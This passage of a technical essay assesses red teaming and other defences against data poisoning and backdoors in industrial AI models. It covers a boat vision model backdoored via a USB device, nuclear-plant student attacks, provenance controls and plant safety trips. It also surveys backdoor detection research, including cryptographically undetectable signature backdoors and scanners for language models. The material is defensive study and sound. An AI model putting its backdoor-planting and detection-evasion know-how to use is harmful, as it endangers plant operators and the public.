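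The team looked for a route to the training data before attacking the model. It built a USB device that imitates a keyboard and, once somebody plugs it in, runs a program that plants a backdoor in the data. Windows 11's antivirus software did not detect the program. The program could also alter the validation and test data, so the developers' checks would not have revealed the problem. The backdoor's trigger was a brightly coloured patch that anyone could print and hang on another vessel.

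For the riskier trials at sea, the team ran the same vision model on a much smaller boat and kept manual control of the throttle. The poisoned model behaved normally until the patch came into view, then failed to recognise the vessel carrying it, and the boat hit that vessel. Bright patches worked at greater distances than camouflaged ones. The sun's position also affected the attack, and salt or water on the camera housing weakened it. The team left precise measurement of these effects to later work.

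Some other attacks were poor choices for a real attacker. Subtle changes to the camera images fooled the model on a computer, but at sea the attacker would have to alter the live video, and anyone with that much access could take over the boat more simply. The team assessed theft of the model only on paper, which is sensible when time is limited, as long as the team reports it, as it did here. The main weakness of the case as evidence is that the vision system was a prototype with no defences against such attacks, so the collision shows what can happen to an unprotected model but provides little evidence of how well any particular protection works.

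Idaho National Laboratory's August 2022 report describes six attack scenarios for future nuclear plants, including a backdoor in a model that classifies the reactor's condition and an insider who copies a model. Student teams from two universities, made up mostly of undergraduates, built working versions of the attacks with data from reactor simulators. In the backdoor attack, the team added a fixed pattern to twelve of the simulator's readings and retrained a model that distinguishes steady operation from a transient (a disturbance). The attacker could choose which of the two answers the pattern would produce.

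At first the attack worked in only about 75% of runs when the chosen answer was "transient" and about 50% when it was "steady". The team eventually traced the failures to a bug in its own program, which sometimes modified a part of the network that mattered for the opposite answer. After a five-line fix, the attack succeeded in all twelve new runs for "transient" and all six for "steady".

This episode is relevant to any report of a failed attack. If an attack works half the time, a single run has an even chance of failing, and three independent runs will all fail one time in eight. Running more seeds reduces this risk, but it would not have revealed that the attack itself was faulty. The students followed good practice by reproducing the attack on standard images of handwritten digits and clothes before moving to reactor data, but this did not expose the fault.

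The report also shows why readers need the underlying counts. In an evasion test on a different model, Spirito and colleagues say that changing about 0.12% of the test data cut accuracy from around 94% to 50%. But the detailed results show between 59 and 68 altered rows out of 503, or 12% to 14%. Even if the model got every altered row wrong, accuracy over the full set could fall by no more than 14 percentage points. The 50% figure presumably covers only the altered rows, in which case the attack had a considerably smaller effect than the summary sentence suggests.

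The teams also switched different numbers of training labels. One model got steadily worse as the number of false labels rose. Another model's results were erratic, which the student responsible thought might be because it was only 72% accurate on clean data. Testers should therefore check that the clean model is reasonably accurate before they interpret the effects of poisoning.

Spirito, who led the project, cautions that many of the written scenarios may not be likely to succeed, since the writers were not necessarily experts in how plants operate. This makes the work weaker evidence about real intruders. But undergraduates subverted several kinds of model within a year, so the modelling part of an attack does not seem to require rare skill.

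These cases give mixed support to the claim that attacks find what reviews miss. In Plymouth, the team learned much of what was useful by reading documents and talking to staff, including that there were vulnerable software libraries, no policy on attacks against AI and no backup sensors. A competent reviewer could have found all of these without an attack. The attack proved that such weaknesses could lead to a collision and revealed details about sunlight and salt that no document contained. Testing made a clearer difference in the steel and water studies, where it showed which of several plausible attacks did damage. A reviewer who relied on the common opinion of replay attacks would have been wrong about the testbed.

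### The objection that red teaming can be for show

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) collects the main criticisms of AI red teaming. The field has no consensus on the practice's scope, structure or assessment criteria, which has raised concerns that some exercises are done for show and do little to reduce risk. The term could cover three weeks of sustained testing on a utility's data historian or an afternoon of entering hostile prompts into a maintenance chatbot.

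According to the same paper, teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it, and most AI experts do not consider insiders. The paper is mainly about generative AI, so it is only indirect evidence about how people test pump detectors. Its criticism about insiders still applies to plants, where the engineer who exports the historian's records is an insider.

Majumdar and colleagues consider even a thorough exercise merely performative unless the organisation tracks what the red team found, ranks the problems by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. The Plymouth procedure partly guards against this by including a retest and requiring the team to list its assumptions and the areas it could not examine thoroughly.

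Majumdar and colleagues recommend that companies keep red teaming, but as part of a wider programme of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. Majumdar and colleagues report that CISA also regards AI red teaming as part of TEVV, which should itself build on established software testing practice.

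For the pump detector, a red team might discover that a contractor's laptop can edit the maintenance log. The testers then run a poisoning test with exactly that access, at budgets up to the largest the laptop allows. The utility closes the route and strengthens the data screening, the red team tries again, and the testers repeat the measurement. After that, the poisoning test can run automatically at every monthly retraining, which would be far too often to bring back the red team. The red team returns when the plant changes its network, its supplier or the way it collects data, because the automatic test only covers attacks somebody has already thought of.

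This seems a good answer to the charge of vagueness, because the poisoning test has fixed conditions that another team can repeat, even if the red-team exercise does not. But it weakens the original view. Attempted attacks may still be the most persuasive part of such a programme, but they cannot be all of it. A detector that raises alarms almost constantly, like the one Ozbek and colleagues dropped from their study, would be very hard to evade, and a red team might report that its attacks had failed. Only ordinary validation on clean data would expose the false alarms.

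## The case for putting data controls and plant safeguards before tests

A red team may prove that a contractor's laptop can edit the maintenance log, but the utility is no safer until someone blocks that access. Partly for this reason, some specialists would spend money on other protections first. Data-security specialists want strict control over what enters the training set. Process-safety engineers, who design plants to survive the failure of individual parts, would assume that the model will eventually be wrong and limit the harm it can do. Both groups would still use a red team, but for a different kind of work.

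### Stopping false data before training

Before training, a false record is a separate entry in a file, with a date and usually an author, so an engineer can question it and delete it. Once a model has been trained on that record, inspecting the model is unlikely to reveal the record's influence. If a test exposes the poisoning, the usual repair is to retrain on clean data, but a plant cannot do that unless it can tell which of its records are clean.

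The clearest official statement of this view is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies conclude that data poisoning "must be addressed from a supply chain perspective". They also recommend adversarial testing, but in only one of the six life-cycle stages they describe, whereas they list data supply chain risks in all six.

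Their best example comes from outside industry. Some large public image collections are lists of web addresses. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put a different picture there. Buying enough addresses for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one collection as little as $60. If a supplier trained a camera model on such a collection before teaching it to spot dented tins, the model could inherit the effects of the altered pictures. A cheap defence is for the compiler of the list to attach a hash to each picture, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. The downloader then discards every picture that no longer matches its code.

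For the pump detector, the agencies' recommendations would work roughly like this:

1. When readings enter the archive, software calculates a hash of them and the utility signs it digitally. Anyone can later check who vouched for the data and whether it has changed.
2. A ledger records every later change. People can add entries to it but cannot edit or remove old ones.
3. Whoever changes a record signs the change. If an engineer cuts out three hours when the pump was faulty, the ledger keeps both versions and her signature.
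4. Before each training run, the software checks the archive's certificate. If the check fails, training stops and the utility audits the whole archive.

The provenance of data is the record of where it came from and what people did to it. Keeping this record need not be a burden for a small detector. At one hash per day, eighteen months of readings need about 550 hashes, and the utility can use a mismatch to find which day to check. In the Plymouth boat exercise, hashes stored on a different machine should also have exposed any changes that the red team's program made to the training, validation and test data.

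Access controls and logs are more ordinary safeguards. In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised plant operators to know where their training data is stored, keep it within their own control, and manage who can view or modify it. They also advised operators to find out how AI vendors access that data, especially from abroad or through the cloud. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data to the AI system through a one-way transfer and an audited holding area, so that the AI system never has standing access to the plant's network. The holding area would be a natural place to calculate the hashes.

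Separation of duties, which means that no one person can carry out a sensitive change alone, gets little explicit attention in either set of guidance. The nearest passage is where NSA and its partners say the ledger is meant to help ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". A ledger makes manipulation detectable but does not prevent it. An engineer who exports the records, corrects the labels and starts the training can still poison the detector, and although the ledger will record her changes, someone else has to read it to find them. A large refinery can require a second person to approve label changes, but a small utility with two engineers will find this hard, particularly when one is on leave.

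### Parts lists for AI components

These controls protect data that the utility holds, but not the supplier's partly trained model, whose training history the utility has not seen. The usual proposal for this gap is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. CISA and its partners advise plants to request one from OT vendors and to find out where the vendors host their models.

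In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published a minimum list of entries for AI systems. They come on top of the entries for ordinary software, which CISA and a larger group of agencies revised in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The most useful entries against poisoning are probably these:

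| Entry | What it records | Use for the pump detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | A code calculated from the model file | The utility can check that it received the file on the list |
| Model description | Known weaknesses, and earlier models that this one builds on | Shows whether the supplier started from somebody else's model |
| Dataset provenance | Who contributed the data, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it | Shows whether other customers' pumps supplied readings |
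| Dataset hash | A code calculated from the dataset file | An auditor can check that a file under review is the one on the list |
| Dataset dependencies | Software that people used to label, filter and manage the data | Points to tools that an attacker might have reached |
| Security metrics | Measures such as resistance to outside manipulation | Gives adversarial test results a place |

Such a list can reveal that an attacker replaced the model file between the supplier's server and the pump, because the new file's hash will not match the one listed. But if the attacker poisoned the model before the supplier calculated the hash, the poisoned file will match.

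The entries are also voluntary and can contain little information. The company compiling the list may not be the one that made the model, and it may enter "unknown" for the hash if it lacks access to the file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that a parts list is not enough and needs to be connected to tools such as vulnerability scanners. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency in the group, adds that the document will probably need to be adapted as AI develops.

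A more practical problem is that the supplier's SBOM describes the model as delivered, but the utility finishes the training and repeats it every month. After the first run, the model hash in the SBOM no longer matches the model running in the plant, and only the utility can write an updated version.

NSA and its partners suggest that buyers require suppliers to formally certify that datasets and models are free from *known* compromised data, but a supplier that never checked could honestly sign this. The agencies also say that providers of large general-purpose models would ideally show evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works. It is sensible to ask the same of a pump-detector supplier, using tests to support a data control.

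### What a signature leaves open

Suppose the temperature sensor on the pump's bearing signs every reading before sending it. The bearing is at 95°C, but somebody has moved the sensor to a cooler part of the casing, where it measures 60°C. The controller, the historian and the training script each verify the signature and pass the reading on. The valid signature proves that nobody changed the reading after the sensor sent it, but not that the reading matches the bearing's temperature.

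NSA and its partners give a similar warning about content credentials, the signed labels that record a media file's origin and edits. The labels provide context, but they cannot show on their own whether the content is true.

In most plants the gap is wider than in this example, because industrial protocols typically have no authentication. A utility with ordinary equipment could not sign readings until they reached the historian. It would then archive, with its own valid signature, any false readings an attacker had introduced at the sensor, on its cable or on the link from the controller.

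This matters most for the slow attack on retraining that Kravchik and colleagues described. Every record in that attack is authentic in the ledger's sense, because the historian received those values and nobody edited them afterwards. Removing statistically unusual records before training, as NSA and its partners recommend, may not help either, because the attacker has chosen steps too small to look unusual.

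The agencies' advice on telling drift from attack could mislead a plant whose data is being poisoned slowly. They suggest that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, meaning natural change in the data, and that abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule of thumb is probably right for most systems, but a maintenance team that followed it in this case would attribute the change to wear in the pump and retrain the model.

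Comparing the data with a source the attacker does not control does help. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and the same check would work for training data. A technician who holds a thermometer to the bearing once a month and writes the number in a notebook gives the utility a small set of readings that no intruder on the network can change. These readings would not stop a fast attack, but an attacker who needs months of gradual change would have to keep the false readings close to the technician's.

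### Testing the route to the data

If the data controls are the main defence, a red team should leave the model alone and try to get an altered record past them. For the pump detector, it could:

- change one reading in the export after the utility has signed it, and see whether training stops
- edit the maintenance log from the contractor's laptop, and see whether anybody queries the entry
- swap the supplier's model file for a different one, and see whether anybody compares the hash
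- try to obtain the signing key, or talk a second engineer into approving a change she has not read
- send a false temperature from a test sensor, which the signatures will certainly accept, and see whether a cross-check catches it.

The team can do this on a copy of the pipeline with harmless marked records. The results are also easier to act on than a change in F1. If the team finds that two of six routes let an altered record reach the training script, the utility knows which routes to fix. The finding still applies after the next retraining, whereas a poisoning test measures models that the utility may replace within the month.

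This exercise tests the plant's controls, so it can show how an attacker would get in but not how much damage they could do. If the utility closes five routes and finds the sixth too expensive to close, it needs to measure that damage with a poisoning test that uses the access the sixth route gives.

### Keeping the plant safe when the model is wrong

Data controls will eventually fail somewhere. CISA and its partners say of AI security in general that risk "cannot be reduced to zero" and that incidents are inevitable. Process-safety engineers have long assumed that parts will fail, and they design plants around valves that stick and controllers that crash. To them, a poisoned model is another part that may do the wrong thing.

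IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, distinguishes the basic process control system, which routinely runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which steps in when the process approaches a dangerous state. The safety system consists of sensors, a controller and devices such as shut-off valves. IEC (2003), the first edition of the standard's main part, required the control system to be separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless the company built the control system to the same standard. IEC (2016) replaced that text, but the contents list of the amended current edition still has clauses on the control system as a layer of protection and on failures that affect several layers at once. The limits given here are from 2003, so plant operators should check them against the current wording.

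The standard treats protection as a series of layers, each of which should work if the previous one fails. Control comes first, then alarms and automatic trips, then measures that reduce the harm, and finally emergency response. Engineers rate each layer by its risk reduction factor. A factor of 100 means the layer lets through one dangerous event in 100. The 2003 edition caps the factor below 10 for a control system that does not meet the standard. A safety function at the lowest of the four safety integrity levels has a factor between 10 and 100, and one at the next level has a factor between 100 and 1,000.

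On this reasoning, a plant should not rely heavily on a model that adjusts ordinary controls, however well it scored under attack. The 2003 edition also notes that the control system may itself cause the dangerous event. If the model raised the pressure, it should get no credit as a safeguard against high pressure. Extensive adversarial testing might halve the number of successful attacks, while a modest independent trip stops more than nine in ten dangerous demands. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the factors describe accidental equipment failures and nobody has measured them against intelligent attackers. Still, the gap is large enough to explain why better robustness scores seldom impress safety engineers.

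An independent trip is the main safeguard, and CISA and its partners recommend three others that work alongside it.

With a hard limit, the controller accepts the model's requests only within a fixed range and rate of change. The limit has to sit outside the model, where neither a training run nor the supplier's remote connection can alter it. CISA and its partners recommend establishing safe operating bounds, but they also write that thresholds can shift over time from fixed set points to anomaly detection. The safeguard would then depend on a detector, which an attacker could also poison if it learns from plant data. A plant that makes this shift should keep the fixed limit as a backstop.

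A fallback returns the plant to traditional automation or manual operation if the AI system misbehaves. Operators should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the switch, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system. However, a performance threshold may trigger the switch too late if the model has a backdoor. CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant manually.

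**Human confirmation** requires an operator to approve the model's recommendation before the plant acts on it. CISA and its partners want plants to limit AI control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For systems that only advise, they suggest sending recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Human confirmation works well against absurd recommendations but less well against plausible ones, particularly if the model has been right for a long time and the operator's screen shows the same false readings the model received.

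### A request for unsafe pressure

Suppose a vessel normally runs at 6 bar. A model recommends the pressure that uses the least energy, and the controller applies it automatically. An attacker has poisoned the model so that it recommends 12 bar at a certain combination of feed temperature and flow. The vessel has an alarm at 8 bar, an independent trip at 9 bar and a mechanical relief valve at 10 bar.

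1. The combination occurs one night, and the model asks for 12 bar.
2. The controller should refuse anything above 7.5. But an engineer widened that limit during commissioning and forgot to restore it, so the request goes through.
3. The controller starts closing the outlet valve, and the pressure climbs. The alarm sounds at 8 bar. The only operator on shift is dealing with a leak elsewhere.
4. At 9 bar a second pressure sensor, with its own cable to a separate safety controller, crosses the trip point. The safety controller shuts the feed valve and opens a vent.
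5. The pressure falls, and the vessel stays shut down until somebody resets it. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires this by default, along with a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the safety controller.

The safety controller took no input from the model. It would have acted the same way if the cause had been a software bug or an engineer typing 12 instead of 7, so nobody had to foresee this particular attack. This is the main advantage of the approach, because every test of the model itself leaves some attacks untested.

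The trip also depends on other assumptions, which a poisoned model can violate. The 2003 edition requires designers to record what might cause a dangerous demand on the trip, how often they expect one and how quickly the trip must respond. Suppose they assumed that pressure never rises faster than 0.05 bar per second. If the feed valve takes four seconds to close, the pressure overshoots the trip point by 0.2 bar. If the model can raise the pressure at 0.3 bar per second, the overshoot is 1.2 bar and the pressure exceeds the relief valve's setting.

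Frequency matters too. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once a century on average, and an annual check finds it. Each fault then lasts about half a year, so the trip is out of action 1/200 of the time. If ordinary failures push the vessel to 9 bar once every ten years, then, leaving the relief valve aside,

accidents per year = 1/10 × 1/200 = 1/2,000

A poisoned model that commanded 12 bar every week would make accidents about twenty times as frequent, or about one a century, because almost any hidden fault in the trip would meet a dangerous demand within days. In practice the staff would presumably disconnect the model after the second or third shutdown, but a patient attacker would disable the trip first and then have the model command 12 bar only once.

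Even a trip that works perfectly stops the vessel. A competitor or extortionist who only wants to cause lost production would be satisfied with a shutdown every week.

### What safeguards miss

Safety trips respond to physical quantities such as pressure, temperature and level, but much of what industrial AI does involves no quantity that would set off a trip. When a poisoned inspection model passes a cracked steel slab as sound, no trip activates, and the harm occurs later at a customer's site.

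When a camera inspects products, the closest thing to a safeguard is a person checking a random sample. Suppose a food factory makes 50,000 tins a day, staff inspect one in 200 by hand, and a camera running a poisoned model wrongly passes 50 damaged tins a day. On average, staff will take four days to catch a damaged tin, by which time about 200 will have left the line. They may then treat the one they catch as an ordinary miss. This may be acceptable for dented tins, but it would not be for brake components.

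An alarm that fails to sound is a similar case. The pump detector sends no commands, so a hard limit has nothing to block. If the pump also has a simple temperature trip, it will stop before the bearing seizes, but the utility loses the days or weeks of warning that it bought the detector for. Equipment without a trip will fail. The loss is greater if the utility has reduced its scheduled inspections since installing the detector, which is often the reason for buying one.

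An attacker can also do harm within the limits. A model that always outputs a setpoint of 7.4 bar when the limit is 7.5 may waste energy and wear out seals for years without triggering any safeguard.

The most dangerous gap is a sensor that the model and the safeguard share. In the pressure example, suppose the vessel had only one pressure sensor, and an attacker made it report 6 bar while the true pressure was 11. The controller would not reduce the pressure, the trip would not act, and the operator's screen would look normal. Only the relief valve would still work, because it responds to the pressure itself. In 2003, IEC allowed a plant to use one device for both control and safety, even where the device's failure would cause the very demand that the trip has to meet, if an analysis confirmed that the overall risk was acceptable. According to the accompanying note, the safety system may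 then be unable to respond, and the shared equipment needs a sufficiently low rate of dangerous failures. But a failure rate does little to measure the risk that someone will make the sensor fail on purpose.

### Buncefield

An accident in 2005 shows how this can happen without any attacker or AI. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the explosion at an oil depot near Hemel Hempstead, a gauge on a petrol tank stuck at 3:05 a.m. The tank kept filling, but none of its three high-level alarms sounded because all three took their reading from the stuck gauge.

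An independent safeguard, a switch that should have closed the incoming pipelines, also failed. After each periodic test, staff needed to padlock the switch's test lever in place. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and left it off, so the tests left the switch effectively inoperable. Petrol began to overflow by 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

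Several details of the accident are relevant to poisoned models. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months, so there had been plenty of warning. Later versions of the gauge system could compare the tank level with data on filling and raise an alarm if they disagreed. That check should catch a false level reading caused by a stuck gauge, or by an intruder who does not also control the filling data. Everyone in the control room could also change the alarm settings. The COMAH Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident, but an attacker with access to any of their accounts could have silenced the alarms without touching the gauge.

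Control and safety systems have also become less separate than textbook diagrams suggest. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), from a British industry group on functional safety, describes designs ranging from complete physical separation to a single controller for both control and safety. It calls full separation a legacy concept and says that designs with a shared network are increasingly prevalent. Some of these also share an engineering workstation, the computer from which staff program both systems. Access protection normally prevents accidental changes to the safety system from that computer, but stopping someone who has taken it over is harder. The 61508 Association says that cyber risk increases with integration, even though products of every design carry third-party certification. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the safety controller's certificate whether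 an intruder who can reprogram the model's host can also reprogram the trip.

### Testing the safeguard

A red team that takes this view can assume the worst about the model without poisoning anything. It can replace the model with a short program that sends whatever outputs the team chooses, and see what the rest of the plant allows. This takes much less work than training twenty poisoned models, and it covers attacks on the model's outputs that nobody has invented yet. The test should run on a simulator connected to a real safety controller, or during a planned shutdown, and never on a running process.

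For the pressure vessel, the team would ask for 12 bar and check that the controller refuses. It would then remove the limit, raise the pressure as fast as the model could, and measure how far the pressure overshoots when the trip acts. It would also try to change the trip point from the engineering workstation. To find any sensor that serves both the model and the trip, it would trace the cables, or at least check the drawings and trace some of the cables. It would then feed a false value into any shared sensor. To test human confirmation, it could put one harmful recommendation among a shift's ordinary ones and record whether the operator approves it. Given what happened at Buncefield, the team would also check that every safeguard still works after testing.

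The results would justify a strong claim about explosions but only a weak one about other harms. For a camera that passes cracked slabs, or a detector that gives no alarm as a bearing wears out, the substitute program would show only that no safeguard prevents the harm when the model fails. In these cases the plant has to check a sample by hand, keep some of its old inspections, or go back to testing the model.

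## Whether tests can find poisoning already in a finished model

A plant that goes back to testing the model has to decide whether it is checking that its training process would resist a new poisoning attempt or that the model it already has is not poisoned. The two questions need different tests, and a report titled "poisoning assessment" could contain either.

The poisoning test described earlier, in which testers add false records to a copy of the archive and retrain, measures resistance to new poisoning attempts but can miss existing poison completely. Suppose the supplier's partly trained pump detector already contained a backdoor when the utility bought it. Every model in the test, including the supposedly clean ones, would start from that detector, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. A scan of the finished detector checks for existing poison, but a clean result in March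 gives no information about the data the utility will train on in April.

Specialists disagree mainly about whether tests can find poisoning in a finished model. Some cite a mathematical proof that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical test of inputs and outputs, and they would rather rely on records of where the model came from. Others cite scanners that have found most of the backdoors researchers planted to test them. Neither side has much evidence about models like the pump detector.

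### A backdoor with a lock

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, built their proof on digital signatures. A signature scheme has two keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. A dishonest supplier could use this on the pump detector as follows:

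1. The supplier trains an honest detector.
2. It adds a second part to the network, which treats each set of readings as a message followed by a signature and checks the signature with the public key.
3. On ordinary readings the check fails, and the honest detector's answer goes through.
4. To silence the alarm, the attacker takes the readings from a failing bearing and adjusts their last digits until they contain a valid signature. The check succeeds, and the second part changes the answer to "normal".

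A tester who can only send inputs and watch outputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor, so neither more inputs nor a better search would help. Even a tester who had seen several triggered inputs could not produce a new one. The backdoored detector also scores as well as the clean one on ordinary data.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls the training or can edit the finished network, and that the tester has limited computing power and sees only inputs and outputs. It also assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the network's weights, so an unexplained extra block in the network might reveal it.

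The readings must also have room for a signature, which takes about 512 bits in a compact modern scheme. If the detector reads five sensors over thirty moments, it takes in 150 readings, and the attacker would have to set the last three or four binary digits of each. An attacker who controls the link from the pump's controller could do that, but one who can only warm the temperature sensor from outside could not. Rounding in the preprocessing scripts might destroy the signature, although a version with error correction would tolerate some disturbance.

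The same paper has a stronger result for a narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems about lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. However, plants mostly use networks in which training adjusts every layer, and nobody has shown that the method extends to those. The trigger is also easy to copy, since the attacker adds the same pattern to every input.

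Finishing the training on the utility's own data may not erase a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues found that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training. They also proved that a supplier can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. The utility would probably notice such a network, because eighteen months of its own data would have no effect on the detector.

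### When the attacker controls only the data

An intruder who tampers with a sensor or the historian has much less control than a dishonest supplier. The utility's engineer still runs untampered training software, and the intruder can only influence the data it trains on. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoned data alone could produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical defences can find the traces it leaves.

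*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves part of this intuition. If an attacker installs a secret trigger rule only by choosing the labels on poisoned examples, the training software has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could use the same software to learn it too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

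This gives a plant only limited assurance. The defender needs the model's weights and a supply of inputs already labelled as triggering or not, which Kaneko expects to come from red teaming or from analysis after an incident. The proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, so it does not provide a way to detect that a backdoor exists. It also covers only poison that enters through labels. The pump detector learns from a single set of supposedly normal readings, and an attacker who adds bad readings to that set changes the inputs, so the proof probably does not apply.

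The cryptographic argument therefore matters most when a plant buys a trained or partly trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues consider having the supplier prove that it ran the agreed training algorithm. The buyer would also have to provide or verify the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them can be enough to insert a backdoor. If a detector trains in minutes, the utility may find it simpler to train the whole model from scratch with its own random seed. It would then not need to trust the supplier's weights, though it would still need to trust any data the supplier contributed.

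Another remedy doesn't require detecting the poisoning. The plant runs the model several times on each input, adding different random noise each time, and averages the answers. This cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise, so the plant needs a good guess at the trigger's size. On a pump, enough noise to mask a large trigger could also mask the early signs of a worn bearing.

### What TrojAI achieved

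Much of the evidence that scanners work comes from TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. "Trojan" is its word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 24 rounds of detection trials. In each round, the organisers trained a set of models, planted backdoors in some of them, and gave research teams a labelled sample to learn from. NIST kept the remaining models on its own servers and ran the teams' detectors on them. The programme focused on finished models because buyers often cannot see the training data.

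The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. Trigger inversion works back from a particular output to find a small change to the inputs that reliably forces it. If that change is suspiciously small, it may be a trigger. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models.

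The usual score in these trials is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One team's weight analysis scored as follows:

| Type of model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 |
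| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 |
| Agents trained by trial and error, first round | 0.99 |
| Agents trained by trial and error, second round | 0.95 |
| Language processing | 0.95 |

The models in the first malware round were small networks that took as input 135 numbers describing a PDF file, so they are the closest in size to a pump detector. A score of 0.99 on them is encouraging. But a score of 0.75 means that a clean model looks more suspicious than a poisoned one in a quarter of comparisons, so a buyer could not rely on it much.

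The high scores also depended on data that a plant would not have. The weight-analysis detectors learned from collections of similar models already labelled as clean or poisoned, and no utility has such a collection of pump detectors. Later rounds gave the teams fewer examples, in some cases one clean and one poisoned model, and most teams adapted. Even so, Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily became too closely fitted to a particular round. Many were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Methods that worked on images often failed on text without considerable rework.

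Backdoors were particularly hard to detect in large models with simple tasks, since spare capacity makes a backdoor easier to conceal. This could apply to a camera model that began as a large general-purpose vision network and now only has to separate dented tins from sound ones. A backdoor should be easier to detect in the pump detector, which is small and has to model several linked readings.

False alarms arose because clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and these behave much like planted triggers. An inspection model might learn to classify slabs photographed beside a yellow guard rail as sound, because the line with the rail happened to produce good steel. If a scanner flagged this shortcut, the plant should fix it, since an attacker could exploit it, but would be wrong to accuse its supplier of sabotage.

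Detectors had mixed results on weak backdoors. In a language-model round, four teams had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst did roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the median drop in AUC on weak backdoors was less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor would be of little use to an attacker who needs a pump alarm to stay silent throughout, but it could suit one who wants a camera to pass one cracked slab in three.

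### Newer scanners for language models

Recent scanners mostly target language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner did not need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim, or to retrain anything. These figures apply to backdoors that always produce the same output. The sample of clean models is also small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

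The scanner relies on a poisoned model memorising some of its poisoned training text and reproducing it when generating text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a different backdoor, which responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages was related to the backdoor. The test covered a single backdoor and did not use the complete scanner, but it suggests that the 36 out of 41 result may not carry over to triggers defined by meaning.

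*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines how fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower task, changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoor in the paper. It also flagged two of six clean models, apparently only because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, the scanner flagged none of the six and, in that run, still caught all the poisoned ones. The original false-alarm rate came entirely from models trained in one way, and for one family of models the alarm threshold still depends on a single clean example. A utility that retrains every month with slightly different settings could easily get similar false alarms.

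Other scanners miss whole classes of trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that the scanner BAIT missed backdoors triggered by input length.

### Sensor readings and factory cameras

None of these trials used a plant's sensor readings or factory inspection images. For the images, the closest evidence is TrojAI's work on object detection models, the type that the Norwegian and Finnish researchers poisoned in their steel study.

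The pump detector works by prediction, so research on forecasting models is probably the most relevant to it. *BadTime* (2025) demonstrated backdoors in models that forecast many linked series at once. Its attacker controls the training, and the victim can try to clean the model only after receiving it. Defences are far less developed, and *TimeGuard* (2026) describes them as "largely unexplored" for forecasting. It names one notable effort, a competition connected with AI for space operations, in which entrants have to detect and reconstruct fixed trigger patterns in poisoned forecasting models. A method that did well there would be worth trying on the pump detector, although a fixed pattern is presumably one of the easier triggers to find.

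### Looking through the data

If the utility has the training data, it can have somebody inspect that instead of the model. Reviewers can rarely read everything, so they take a random sample. If a share p of the records is false and the reviewer draws n records, the chance of drawing no false ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

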